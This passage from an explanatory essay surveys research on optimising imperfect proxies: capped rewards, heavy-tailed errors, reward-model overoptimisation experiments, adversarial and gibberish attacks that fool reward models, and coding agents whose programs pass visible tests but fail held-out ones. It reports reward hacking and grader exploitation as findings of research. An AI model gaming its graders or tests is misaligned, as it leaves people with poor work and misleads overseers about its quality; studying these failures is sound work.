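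With a cap of 4, however, 76% of the drafts at the cap are exploits, and the winner averages 1.0. With a cap of 5, nearly all the drafts at the cap are exploits. The cap limits an exploit's score but not how often exploits occur, so it works only if honest drafts reach the cap more often than exploits do.

A cap also discards all information about how options above it differ. The loss is small when value is normally distributed, since even a perfect judge choosing among 100,000 drafts would find one worth only 4.4. When honest value follows a power law with tail index 3, as in the earlier variant, an uncapped search of 100,000 drafts reaches an average value of 63 despite the exploits. A cap of 3 would reduce this to 4.5.

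Kwa and colleagues make the same point about an agent that trades shares. Profits are heavy-tailed, so clipping the agent's reward removes its incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. Suppose a trade earns $20,000 with a probability of 99% and loses $10 million otherwise. On average it loses about $80,000. If the reward counts any loss above $1 million as $1 million, the trade appears to gain about $10,000 on average. Clipping is safer when the reward was never the real goal, as with the Atari games used to train AI systems, where researchers commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1.

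It also matters whether the developer bounds each individual score or only the average. Kwa and colleagues consider a training goal that applies a bounded function to the system's average score and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If errors are heavy-tailed, the system can get nearly all the available reward from very rare, enormous exploits while otherwise staying almost identical to the starting model, in which case it produces almost no extra true value.

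Even a pass/fail score becomes less trustworthy on problems that take many attempts. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If one attempt in ten passes, about 9% of the passes are false, but if only one in fifty passes, about half are false. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a general version of this result. When human experts rechecked passing answers, the false share was higher for problems that had needed more attempts.

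More attempts can do net harm if submitting a wrong answer is worse than submitting nothing. Stroebl and colleagues ignored the expense of generating attempts and assumed that a wrong program could do up to eight times as much harm as a right one did good. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. Extra attempts go only to problems the model has failed so far, where passing is the weakest evidence that a program is correct.

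### When true value is heavy-tailed too

Kwa's interlocutor expected true value to have about as heavy a tail as the error. If so, the power-law criterion supports the argument that stronger search also finds better solutions, but the criterion assumes that value and error are independent.

Kwa replied that without independence, a system can reach unlimited value with limited error, unlimited error with limited value, or unlimited amounts of both, even with little KL divergence from its starting distribution. Predicting which will happen requires assumptions about how error and value are related and how the search selects. The interlocutor concluded that a theory this flexible could be made to fit any real outcome, including one where optimising the proxy does better than expected.

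The size of a judge's errors alone doesn't determine whether stronger search finds better solutions. Suppose a judge's error on every excellent option is as large as the option's true value. If the judge overrates all options in this way, it scores each at twice its true value and ranks them perfectly. If it instead scores all excellent options zero because they seem too good to be true, the search will never select one.

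### How errors depend on value

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects to treating a proxy's error as random noise. People choose a proxy because it works in the domain they are used to, but outside that domain it can be unrelated or even opposed to true value. Smiles on human-looking faces usually indicate happy humans, but not in a world that contains far more lifelike dummies than people. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is usually informative, but it may be worthless if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

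Defenders of the noise model reply that some features of a proposal raise its rating by making it better, while others, such as an optimistic tone, raise only the rating. Treating the rating as the sum of two independent terms is then a reasonable first approximation. But Kosoy's description fits the drafts example better, because the proxy in that example is perfect in one domain and useless in the other.

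The objection weakens both sides, because if errors depend on the domain, we can't rely on either the theorem under which gains are unlimited or the one under which there are none. The result of stronger search then depends on whether it leaves the familiar domain and on the quality of the options it finds outside that domain.

Dependence between true value and error sometimes makes little difference. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a formula for how much true value a high score implies when value and error are both normally distributed. Suppose value has a variance of 4 and error a variance of 1. By their formula, the top 1% of options by score have an average value of 4.8 if the two are independent, 5.0 if their covariance is 1, and 4.6 if it is −1.

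Dependence between value and error does more damage when the errors vary more than the values. If value has a variance of 1, error has a variance of 4, and each extra point of value lowers the expected error by 1.5 points, then better options get lower scores on average. Stronger search then lowers the expected true value from the start, even though every distribution is normal.

Removing some of a proxy's errors can even make it worse for search. In the example from Kwa and colleagues described earlier, the proxy adds noise only to mediocre options, those with V between −1 and 1. If the same noise affected all options, those scoring above 6 would have an average value of 1.3, and raising the threshold would increase that average without limit. Removing the noise from the good and bad options lowers the average to 0.4 and keeps it from ever exceeding 1, because nearly all the options that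 score that high are now mediocre.

If the noisy range ran from −1 to 0 instead, the average would approach 0 as the threshold rose, which is no better than a random draw. A check for bias would not detect the problem, because the error averages zero at every level of value. The optimistic theorem therefore requires the grader to overrate excellent options about as often as mediocre ones, even though this sounds like a defect.

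### Errors that do no harm, or help

The arguments so far treat an error as harmful or, at best, harmless. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that this is wrong for policy gradient training, the standard way to train language models on a reward. They analyse a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest version, training raises an output's logit, the number that determines its probability, at a rate of

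probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward).

Wrong scores therefore do little harm if they stay below the average, because outputs with below-average scores don't usually gain probability. Wrong scores for very rare outputs also have little effect, because the first factor is tiny.

The beneficial errors involve mediocre outputs. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The mediocre answer's logit initially grows about 90 times as fast as the best answer's, so the model soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time and takes very long to switch to the best one. If the grader wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, the model learns the best answer without first settling on the mediocre one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved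 can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough initially.

A similar effect appeared when a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that followed both could lead it to learn both. In some cases, though, half credit worked when the stricter reward failed.

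Gradient training can be less exposed to rare exploits than best-of-n selection, at least at first. In best-of-n, an exploit with the highest score wins as soon as it appears once, whereas in gradient training, an exploit that the model almost never produces has almost no influence, even if its score is far too high. But the proof guarantees this protection only for a limited training time. With features scaled to length 1, each extra unit of training time requires the wrongly scored outputs to be about 22,000 times rarer for the guarantee to hold. This requirement may be stricter than necessary, but it quickly makes the guarantee useless as training runs get longer. The analysis also assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1, so it doesn't cover the exploits with huge rewards that worry the pessimist most.

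Counting a grader's mistakes is therefore a poor way to predict how well training on it will go. Shang and colleagues trained four language models on 13 reward models each and developed a measure of accuracy that ignores some harmless mistakes. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

### Whether a wider search exploits more

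A pessimist could accept this counterargument and still say that a wider search has more exploits to choose from. Wahi (2026) examines this claim in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* for three ways of improving a language model system: training its weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt.

One version of the claim is true by definition. If one search method can produce every behaviour that another can, and others, then the proxy's largest overestimate among the first method's behaviours is at least as large as among the second's. But we can't infer from this which behaviours the first method will find. The argument also doesn't apply if the first method can produce new behaviours but not all of the second's.

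Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely outputs, all with a true value of 0. The proxy correctly scores the first and third at 0 but wrongly scores the second at 1. One method can shift the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15%, while another can shift them only slightly, to 33%, 40% and 27%. The first method can move more than 20 times as far in KL divergence, but its average error can never exceed the initial one-third because its shift makes the second output less likely. The second method can raise the average error to 0.4.

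In a larger example with five outputs, the average value starts at 0.31. With a proxy that overrates two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n raises true value to 0.68 at eight draws, but further draws lower it towards 0.10. A more limited method, meant to resemble prompt changes within a budget, ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate on the rarest output. But with a second proxy, which overrates a worthless output that is already the most common, the limited method ends at 0.04. Limiting how far a search can go therefore doesn't protect against an exploit close to where the search starts.

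Wahi reports a real case of this kind. Changing a prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new prompt imitated vocabulary the judge tended to approve. The system became no more precise at identifying defects, which was its task.

Limiting how far a search moves from its starting distribution provides some guarantee if the proxy's errors are bounded. When all errors lie within a range of width M, moving a KL divergence of d from that distribution changes the average error by at most M × √(d/2). For M = 1 and d = 0.02, that is 0.1. But at d = 2 the bound is M, which no search could exceed anyway, and keeping the best of 20 drafts can already produce a divergence of about 2.

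### Neglecting what the proxy leaves out

Another argument for pessimism doesn't depend on rare exploits. In 2020, the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled the world as a list of features that all contribute to true value and require resources. Maximising a proxy that covers only some of these features drives the rest to their lowest possible level, because any resources used on them could raise the proxy's score instead.

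Lowering the features a proxy neglects is bad only if those features matter enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this with a condition called compactness: for any level of value, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that trading one feature for another indefinitely will eventually bring value below that level. They prove that the condition holds exactly when maximising any proxy that neglects features eventually pushes value below any given level, provided that some neglected feature can fall far enough.

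The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. Suppose value is happiness plus beauty, x + y, neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The proxy measures only happiness. Compactness holds, and maximising the proxy leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a value of 4.25. A world that starts at x = y = 3, with a value of 6, loses value, but one that starts at x = y = 2, with a value of 4, gains it. The condition is too weak to guarantee that optimisation does harm, because beauty may not be able to fall far enough to offset the gain in happiness.

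An assumption that excludes every value function with a lower limit is too strong, because a proxy can still lead people to a bad outcome when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Under minimal balance, the best feasible states keep at least one neglected feature above its minimum, so maximising the proxy never gives the best result. Actual balance holds if some neglected feature is above its minimum today and reducing it to the minimum would leave the world worse than it is now, whatever else improved. Maximising the proxy then makes the world worse overall. Neth finds this plausible for many real proxies. A department that maximises its number of publications may gain at first, but it would probably end up worse off if its papers became as insignificant as possible.

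Actual balance depends on which states are feasible, though, and a stronger search can make more states feasible by finding more efficient ways of doing things. In Neth's example, starting from x = y = 3, the balance holds with a budget of 20. If a discovery had the same effect as raising the budget above 65, happiness alone could exceed 6, and the narrow search would improve on the starting point even with no beauty left. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out such gains because it fixes the set of feasible states in advance. It also assumes that the search can always trade one feature for another, but in practice many good things are hard to separate. The results also hold only in the long run and don't establish how soon the harm begins.

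### Graders that keep up

Kwa concedes that regular corrections might keep errors small, but this also requires a grader as capable as the model it grades. If a better grader in the drafts example catches nine-tenths of the stronger model's exploits, the remaining exploits are as rare as the weaker model's were, while the stronger model's honest drafts are still worth 2 more than the weaker model's. The stronger model then gives the better result at any number of drafts, with a peak of about 4.8.

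Search can help to find the exploits. A random sample of 1,000 of the weaker model's drafts has only about a 10% chance of containing an exploit. If someone runs 50 searches of 1,000 drafts each and examines only the 50 winners, the chance of seeing at least one exploit is over 99%. This works only if the examiner can recognise an exploit, and Turner worried that a plan designed to fool a grader might also fool the people checking it.

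Adding more graders of the same kind isn't enough. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges, and worked out that a majority vote makes matters worse when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Suppose each judge independently accepts 90% of right answers, 80% of deceptive wrong answers, and no other wrong answers. If 30% of wrong answers are deceptive, a single judge accepts 24% of wrong answers, while a large panel accepts nearly 30% of them and almost all right answers. If half of all answers are right, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 79% with one judge to 77% with the panel.

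Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered updating the proxy. In their model, true value reaches its maximum if the proxy always covers the features that currently add the most and the least value for the resources they use, and all other features stay constant. Neth objects that people would have to measure every feature and its effect on true value, and that they wouldn't need a proxy if they could do that.

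Neth's more modest suggestion is to stop whenever true value starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse, although laws or institutions may force people to continue anyway. The decline can also be small at first. In the drafts example, the weaker model's results peak at 2.9 at around 900 drafts and fall only to 2.8 by 2,000. Someone with a rough sense of direction might not notice the decline until the search was much larger, and by 10,000 drafts half the value is gone.

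## Experiments on learned reward models

A reward model is a proxy that researchers can build, optimise and check under controlled conditions. To make one, developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. They then modify a language model to output a single number for each response, and train it to score the preferred response higher. In the usual method, the predicted chance that people prefer the first response is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first response's score minus the second's. A difference of 2 means a predicted chance of 88%. The formula uses only the difference, so the zero point of the scores is arbitrary.

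Having people judge every response that a search considers would cost too much, so most of the experiments below use a gold reward model instead. This model labels the pairs of responses that train a smaller proxy, then scores the responses that a search selects. The error X is the proxy score minus the gold score, once both are on the same scale. Researchers can then increase search pressure as far as their computing budget allows and measure how both scores change.

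### True value rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion. Starting from a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, they searched for high proxy scores using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

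They found formulas for the gain in gold score, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

- Best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly errors reduce the gain. Larger proxies had a smaller β. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 candidates and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

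The best-of-n formula is a parabola in d, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the score peaked at 1,000 candidates, it would return to its starting level at about 50 billion, assuming that the formula holds that far.

Errors start to grow faster than true value long before true value peaks. The proxy score rises roughly in a straight line with d. If that line has the same initial slope as the gold score, the error is βd², which grows faster than true value once d is more than half its value at the peak. In the same example, this happens at about 11 candidates, when the search has already made three quarters of its total gain in true value. Increasing the number of candidates from 11 to 1,000, which covers almost the whole useful range of this search, adds the last quarter, but adds more error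 than true value.

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further in KL divergence than best-of-n did for the same gain or the same harm. Best-of-n chooses among responses that the starting model already writes, so its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning modifies the model that the previous step produced, and some of the changes are unrelated to the reward. The two methods therefore look very different when compared at equal KL divergence, but much more alike at equal proxy score. Even at equal proxy score, reinforcement learning had larger errors early on and then reached a higher gold score than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare search pressure between methods. Their result also counts against the idea that directed search must do worse than selection.

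Penalising KL divergence during training didn't help in these experiments. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier.

They also repeated the search with a starting model of 6 billion parameters, which is one of the few tests of a more capable searcher. The larger model began with better responses and gained less from the search. Its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, so the more capable searcher didn't exploit the proxy more. But they compared only two sizes, and they say that neither model was powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

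The reinforcement learning formula also fits some methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to stand in for true value and found that the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

The gold score would have kept rising under the bell-curve model with independent errors, so its fall rules out that model. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

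If that is the cause, new training data should help. Developers could periodically pause optimization, collect new comparisons and retrain the proxy. Under their formula, k such rounds can achieve up to k times the best gain of a single round if α and β stay the same in every round. Gao and colleagues expect that assumption to fail once the rounds become too short.

### Measuring the tails

Heavy-tailed errors could also explain the fall. Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They generated 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and examined both models' scores. They also had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

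One of their tools was the Hill estimator, which estimates a tail index from the highest values in a sample. It divides each of the k highest values by the (k+1)th highest and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. This average estimates 1/a, where a is the tail index. For example, if the four highest scores are 20, 12, 11 and 10 and k = 3, the ratios are 2, 1.2 and 1.1, the average logarithm is 0.32, and the estimated tail index is about 3.1. Researchers repeat this for many values of k, and the estimates stabilize if the tail follows a power law.

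The Hill estimator has a weakness when applied to reward models: its result depends on the scores' zero point, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to all four scores in the example changes the estimated index from 3.1 to 5.5. Kwa and colleagues also compared their reward model scores with normal and exponential distributions using plots that don't depend on the zero point.

The OpenAssistant model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for texts that Llama wrote both looked approximately normal, though the Hill estimates for the latter never stabilized. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier higher than an exponential distribution would predict. Their Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of its range, which would mean a tail index of about 5, but fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues consider these scores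 consistent with a light tail too, and they give more weight to the texts from Llama because nobody starts a search from random tokens.

These samples could easily miss the kind of exploit that ruins a large search. If one text in 10,000 were an exploit, as in the drafts example, a sample of 16,000 would usually contain three at most, and they would look like outliers at the end of an otherwise normal curve. The experiments also measured the proxy score, not the error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because two heavy-tailed terms would rarely cancel. That is reasonable for exploits that score high, but measuring scores wouldn't reveal a disaster with an ordinary score, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang worried about.

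Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so Kwa and colleagues also ran a directed search. They used a faster version of a method for finding strings that make chatbots ignore their safety training. The method uses gradients to estimate which token replacements would raise the score, tests the most promising ones and repeats. They ran it for 1,000 rounds on sequences of 133 tokens.

The best sequences scored only modestly higher than Llama's ordinary texts, and Llama would almost never write them. The highest-scoring sequence had a probability of about one in 10^582. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama, but its average score would be less than 0.03 higher. With the same KL divergence, a best-of-n search could choose the best of about 1.7 million texts, which would score about five standard deviations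 above the average if scores are normally distributed.

A KL penalty would therefore keep a model away from these sequences. But Kwa and colleagues searched only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and they warn that stronger optimisation methods might find a heavier tail. They add that the reward models Gao and colleagues used, which aren't public, might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

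If the tails are light, something else must explain why gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think they fell because the proxy's errors depend on true value. The features that make a proxy overrate a response may also make the response worse, as the exploits did in the example of the drafts. This fits well with Gao and colleagues' explanation, because a response can be both unlike the training data and bad. Neither team tested which features were responsible.

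Kwa and colleagues added heavy-tailed errors artificially to confirm that they would do damage if they existed. In a simulation of best-of-n with up to 65,536 candidates, the error usually varied half as much as true value. True value rose steadily with more candidates when the error was normally distributed. With most of the heavy-tailed error distributions, it began to decline at roughly 100 to 1,000 candidates. In a training run, they added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often a response contained the word "the". The model first wrote reasonable text with a few extra uses of "the", and later wrote mostly "the", with proxy scores above a billion. They note that capping the reward would have prevented this.

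### Searches that aim for exploits

Later work has used much stronger searches. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. A low score from the second model is a rough sign that a response is bad. They compared this method with ordinary training on the first model's score, continued for three times as long as was best for quality.

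People then compared each resulting response with an alternative. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the response and people preferred the alternative.

| Reward model | Success after excessive ordinary training | Success when searching for disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 79% |

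The exploits were crude. Skywork gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model rewarded gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340-billion-parameter model rewarded text without punctuation.

Large, highly rated reward models therefore have exploits that a directed search can find. But the middle column counts against the view that optimising a score leads to such exploits even without a directed search. In a similar test with a gold model, excessive ordinary training often produced good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The search that reliably found exploits had an explicit incentive to produce bad responses, which ordinary training lacks.

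Some exploits score far higher than genuine answers. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes an attack in which a language model writes a response and a fixed rule replaces each token with another, so that the reward model receives nonsense. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to raise the nonsense's score. The target was a Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. GPT-5's reference answers averaged 17.5, compared with 33.6 and 43.8 for the two versions of the attack. In the more successful version, every response outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

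This supports Kwa and colleagues' warning about stronger optimisers, though it involves a different reward model. It doesn't establish a heavy tail, because the attack doesn't measure how quickly such responses become rarer as their scores increase. An ordinary language model would probably almost never write them.

How easily a search finds an exploit depends partly on how exact the tokens must be. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studied reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. Its attack added optimised tokens to eight solutions. For one small model, the region of high scores around these tokens was 2.2 times as large as around random ones, so small changes to the tokens often preserved the high score. For a larger model the regions were larger still, but the same tokens didn't raise the scores of eight solutions to new problems. The sample is small, but this result suggests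 that some exploits work only on the problem where a search found them.

Less extreme exploits are common. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of responses, one good and one designed to exploit the scorer. The models scored the good response higher between 68% and 84% of the time, and each did poorly in at least one category. When the exploit was to remove hedges, one model scored the good response higher only 21% of the time. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than a 3-billion-parameter model in most categories.

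Developers can use such exploits to repair a reward model. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of them to the training data as examples of bad responses and repeated the attack on the new reward model. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. The repair mainly delayed the decline in quality, which began after two to three times as many steps of ordinary training. In the test with a gold model, the best quality reached was only slightly higher. The repair also roughly tripled the computation required, and the attack can't find a flaw that both reward models share.

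### How much the comparisons allow a search to gain

Removing exploits can't supply information that the proxy never had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much true value a search can add when M comparisons are all that anyone knows about people's preferences. In their model, the true values of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that a search with KL divergence K can't raise average true value by more than

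σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The first limit comes from the search. The best of n independent normal values with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 log n) above the average. Best-of-n has a KL divergence K of roughly log n, so it gains about σ√(2K). The proof shows that no other method with the same KL divergence can gain more.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so its expected value is the average. Even someone who knew the exact value of every compared response could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM, which gives the second term. The information in the proxy therefore limits the value that any search can get from it.

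This cap rises very slowly with more comparisons. If every response were relevant (p = 1), it would be 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data would raise it by 37%. The two limits also suggest how hard to search, since a KL divergence above about log(pM) can't raise the cap further. In best-of-n, the useful number of candidates therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

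To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, varying M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the number of candidates, up to 8,192, that gave the highest average gold score on 128 new prompts. The gain at this peak grew approximately as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxies, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, compared with 80% for the square root of M and 57% for M.

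The square root of log M is hard to distinguish from log M, which explained 99.0%, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of data. For the larger proxies, statistical tests favoured the square root. Either way, gains grew far more slowly than the amount of data. The result also held, with a slightly worse fit, when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

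The bound doesn't predict that true value will fall. In the model behind it, the ideal proxy scores each response at its expected true value given the comparisons. The highest-scoring response is then worth its score on average, however hard the search, so more search may stop helping but does no harm. Running out of information therefore isn't enough to cause overoptimisation. The proxy must also be overconfident about responses for which the comparisons provide little information, as real reward models often are.

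In their appendix, Aouad and colleagues plot the full curves for proxies trained on four different numbers of comparisons, but they do not quantify how far true value falls after its peak, and their formulas describe only the peaks. Their experiment therefore supports a limit on how much search can increase true value, but does not establish how much search can reduce it.

The appendix also examines the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. All four distributions were skewed to the left, with a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. If that is typical, ordinary chatbot responses don't have the heavy upper tail of true value that would keep exploits from dominating a search's results. Fields in which a few results are worth far more than the rest could be very different.

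### Knowing when to stop

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that, for best-of-n and similar methods, average true value has at most one turning point as search pressure increases: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. If it has a single peak, a searcher can look for that peak by measuring true value on a sample.

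The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose a response is good if its proxy score is between the 80th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and worthless otherwise. The response with the highest proxy score is good 15% of the time with one candidate, 50% with eight, 10% with 100 and 99% with 5,000, so average true value rises, falls and rises again as candidates are added. The conclusion holds if true value changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. That condition may be roughly true for averages over many prompts, where Gao and colleagues saw a single peak, but it can fail for a single prompt.

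Gao and colleagues give an example of such a failure, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the proxy chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it chose a sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it chose one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, so stopping at the first decline would have missed the highest gold score.

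Khalaf and colleagues tested their method on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, using small proxies trained on up to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs the gold score peaked and then fell, and their method found the peak. In others the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, so the best choice was not to search.

They also tried a less greedy method, which picks among the candidates at random with probabilities that increase with the score. In one test, they made the proxy perfect for the lower 95% of responses and reversed its ranking in the top 5%. With 50 candidates, there is about a 92% chance that at least one is in the top 5%, in which case best-of-n picks from that unreliable group. From about 50 candidates on, the less greedy method achieved about 10% more true value than best-of-n. However, tuning it requires measuring the true value of some responses,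 including high-scoring ones where the proxy fails.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) try to decide from the proxy scores alone how greedily to select responses. They rescale the scores to between 0 and 1 and use the Hill estimator to measure how many responses come close to 1, so their "heavy tail" means almost the opposite of what the term usually means. When the tail is heavy, with a value of 10 on their scale, 63% of responses score within 0.01 of the maximum, compared with one in 10^20 when it is light, with a value of 0.1. They recommend best-of-n or something close to it for light tails and more caution for heavy ones.

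This measures only the proxy score, so it can't show whether the error has a heavy tail in the sense of the conditioning theorems. If many responses score near the maximum, most of them may be excellent, or the proxy may be giving similar scores to responses of different quality. The theory behind the recommendation also compares upper bounds on each method's loss, and the actual losses might rank differently.

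Some of Hsu and colleagues' experiments don't need a gold model, because they use school and competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where a program can check the final answer. The researchers tested three language models and four proxies, with up to 1,024 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, best-of-n at first raised accuracy and then typically lowered it, while the proxy score kept rising. Overoptimisation therefore occurs even when true performance is measured without a learned model. Their adaptive method avoided most of the decline and reached a higher peak accuracy than the most cautious method. Their tail measure varied widely among 500 prompts, so a number of candidates that is safe for one prompt may be too many for another.

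### A fixed source and a fallible judge

Nearly all these experiments sample candidates from one fixed language model and vary how many are scored by the proxy. They show the effect of more selection, but don't test the optimist's main claim that a more capable searcher produces better candidates. Testing that would require increasingly capable models, all searching against the same proxy, and a reliable measure of true value for each. Gao and colleagues' comparison of two model sizes comes closest. Bukharin and colleagues did change the kind of candidates their model produces, but they trained it to produce failures, so their success rates show what a deliberate search for failures can find, not what a more capable search would usually choose.

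A gold model also makes mistakes. In the riddle, it rated the pothole sentence above "A sponge", so the second rise in the gold score was probably the gold model's error. The proxies learn from the gold model's labels, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments they also share its architecture, so both may overrate the same responses. If they do, those exploits count as true value, and the harm looks smaller than it is. Conversely, if a search found an excellent response that the gold model underrated, the response would count as an error.

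In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, the measured success rate of attacks depended on the judge. When they attacked the 70-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron model, people judged 83% of the attacks successful, the language model DeepSeek-R1 judged 71% successful, and Llama 405B only 24%. Part of the difference may come from the procedure, since the language models had to give the same verdict with the responses in both orders. Bukharin and colleagues also suspect that the attacks fooled the judges. They used the attacked model as the gold standard in their synthetic experiments, and Aouad and colleagues' gold model is closely related to it.

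## Coding agents scored by tests

Software tests avoid two weaknesses of the reward-model experiments, the fixed source of candidates and the fallible judge. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises programs over many steps. Developers commonly score its work by the share of automated tests that the program passes. Researchers can vary the searcher's capability by running weak and strong models against the same tests. They can also hide some of the tests from the agent and use those to estimate true value without using another model as the judge.

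The proxy score U is the share of visible tests a program passes. The share of held-out tests it passes approximates the true value V, and the proxy error X is the gap between U and V. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has an error of 35 points. Held-out tests can miss faults too, so some researchers also review the code or log what the agent did.

### Stronger models have smaller gaps

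*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser with about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. For each task, the agent receives a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks one feature. About 93 held-out tests check the same features in combination. In a database task, for example, some visible tests check joining two tables and others check grouping rows, while a held-out test checks both in one query. The held-out tests add no new requirements, and every task has a reference program that passes both sets.

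All the models wrote programs that passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models, as ranked by a general knowledge exam, passed more of the held-out tests, so the gap between their visible and held-out scores was smaller, though even the strongest models had some gap. This contradicts the simplest pessimistic prediction, that a more capable searcher makes larger errors, and supports the optimist's main claim, that a more capable searcher produces better work when optimizing the same proxy. But because visible scores were all near 100%, the gap was close to 100% minus the held-out score. The smaller gap and the higher true value are therefore one finding, and we can't tell from the gap alone whether stronger models exploit the tests less.

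The trend holds on average, but there are large exceptions. Claude Code, running the frontier model Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three search methods Zhao and colleagues tried.

Most of the gap came from incomplete work. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because it handled each feature separately and failed on queries that combined them. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but they found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. The database program is closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a search neglects what the proxy leaves out, than to the example with rare exploits among honest drafts.

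Human supervision doesn't prevent this kind of neglect. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision, using a standard suite of over 900 test programs. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests in SpecBench and 83.3% of the held-out ones. In nearly all the failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so passing it didn't require the compiler to reject invalid ones.

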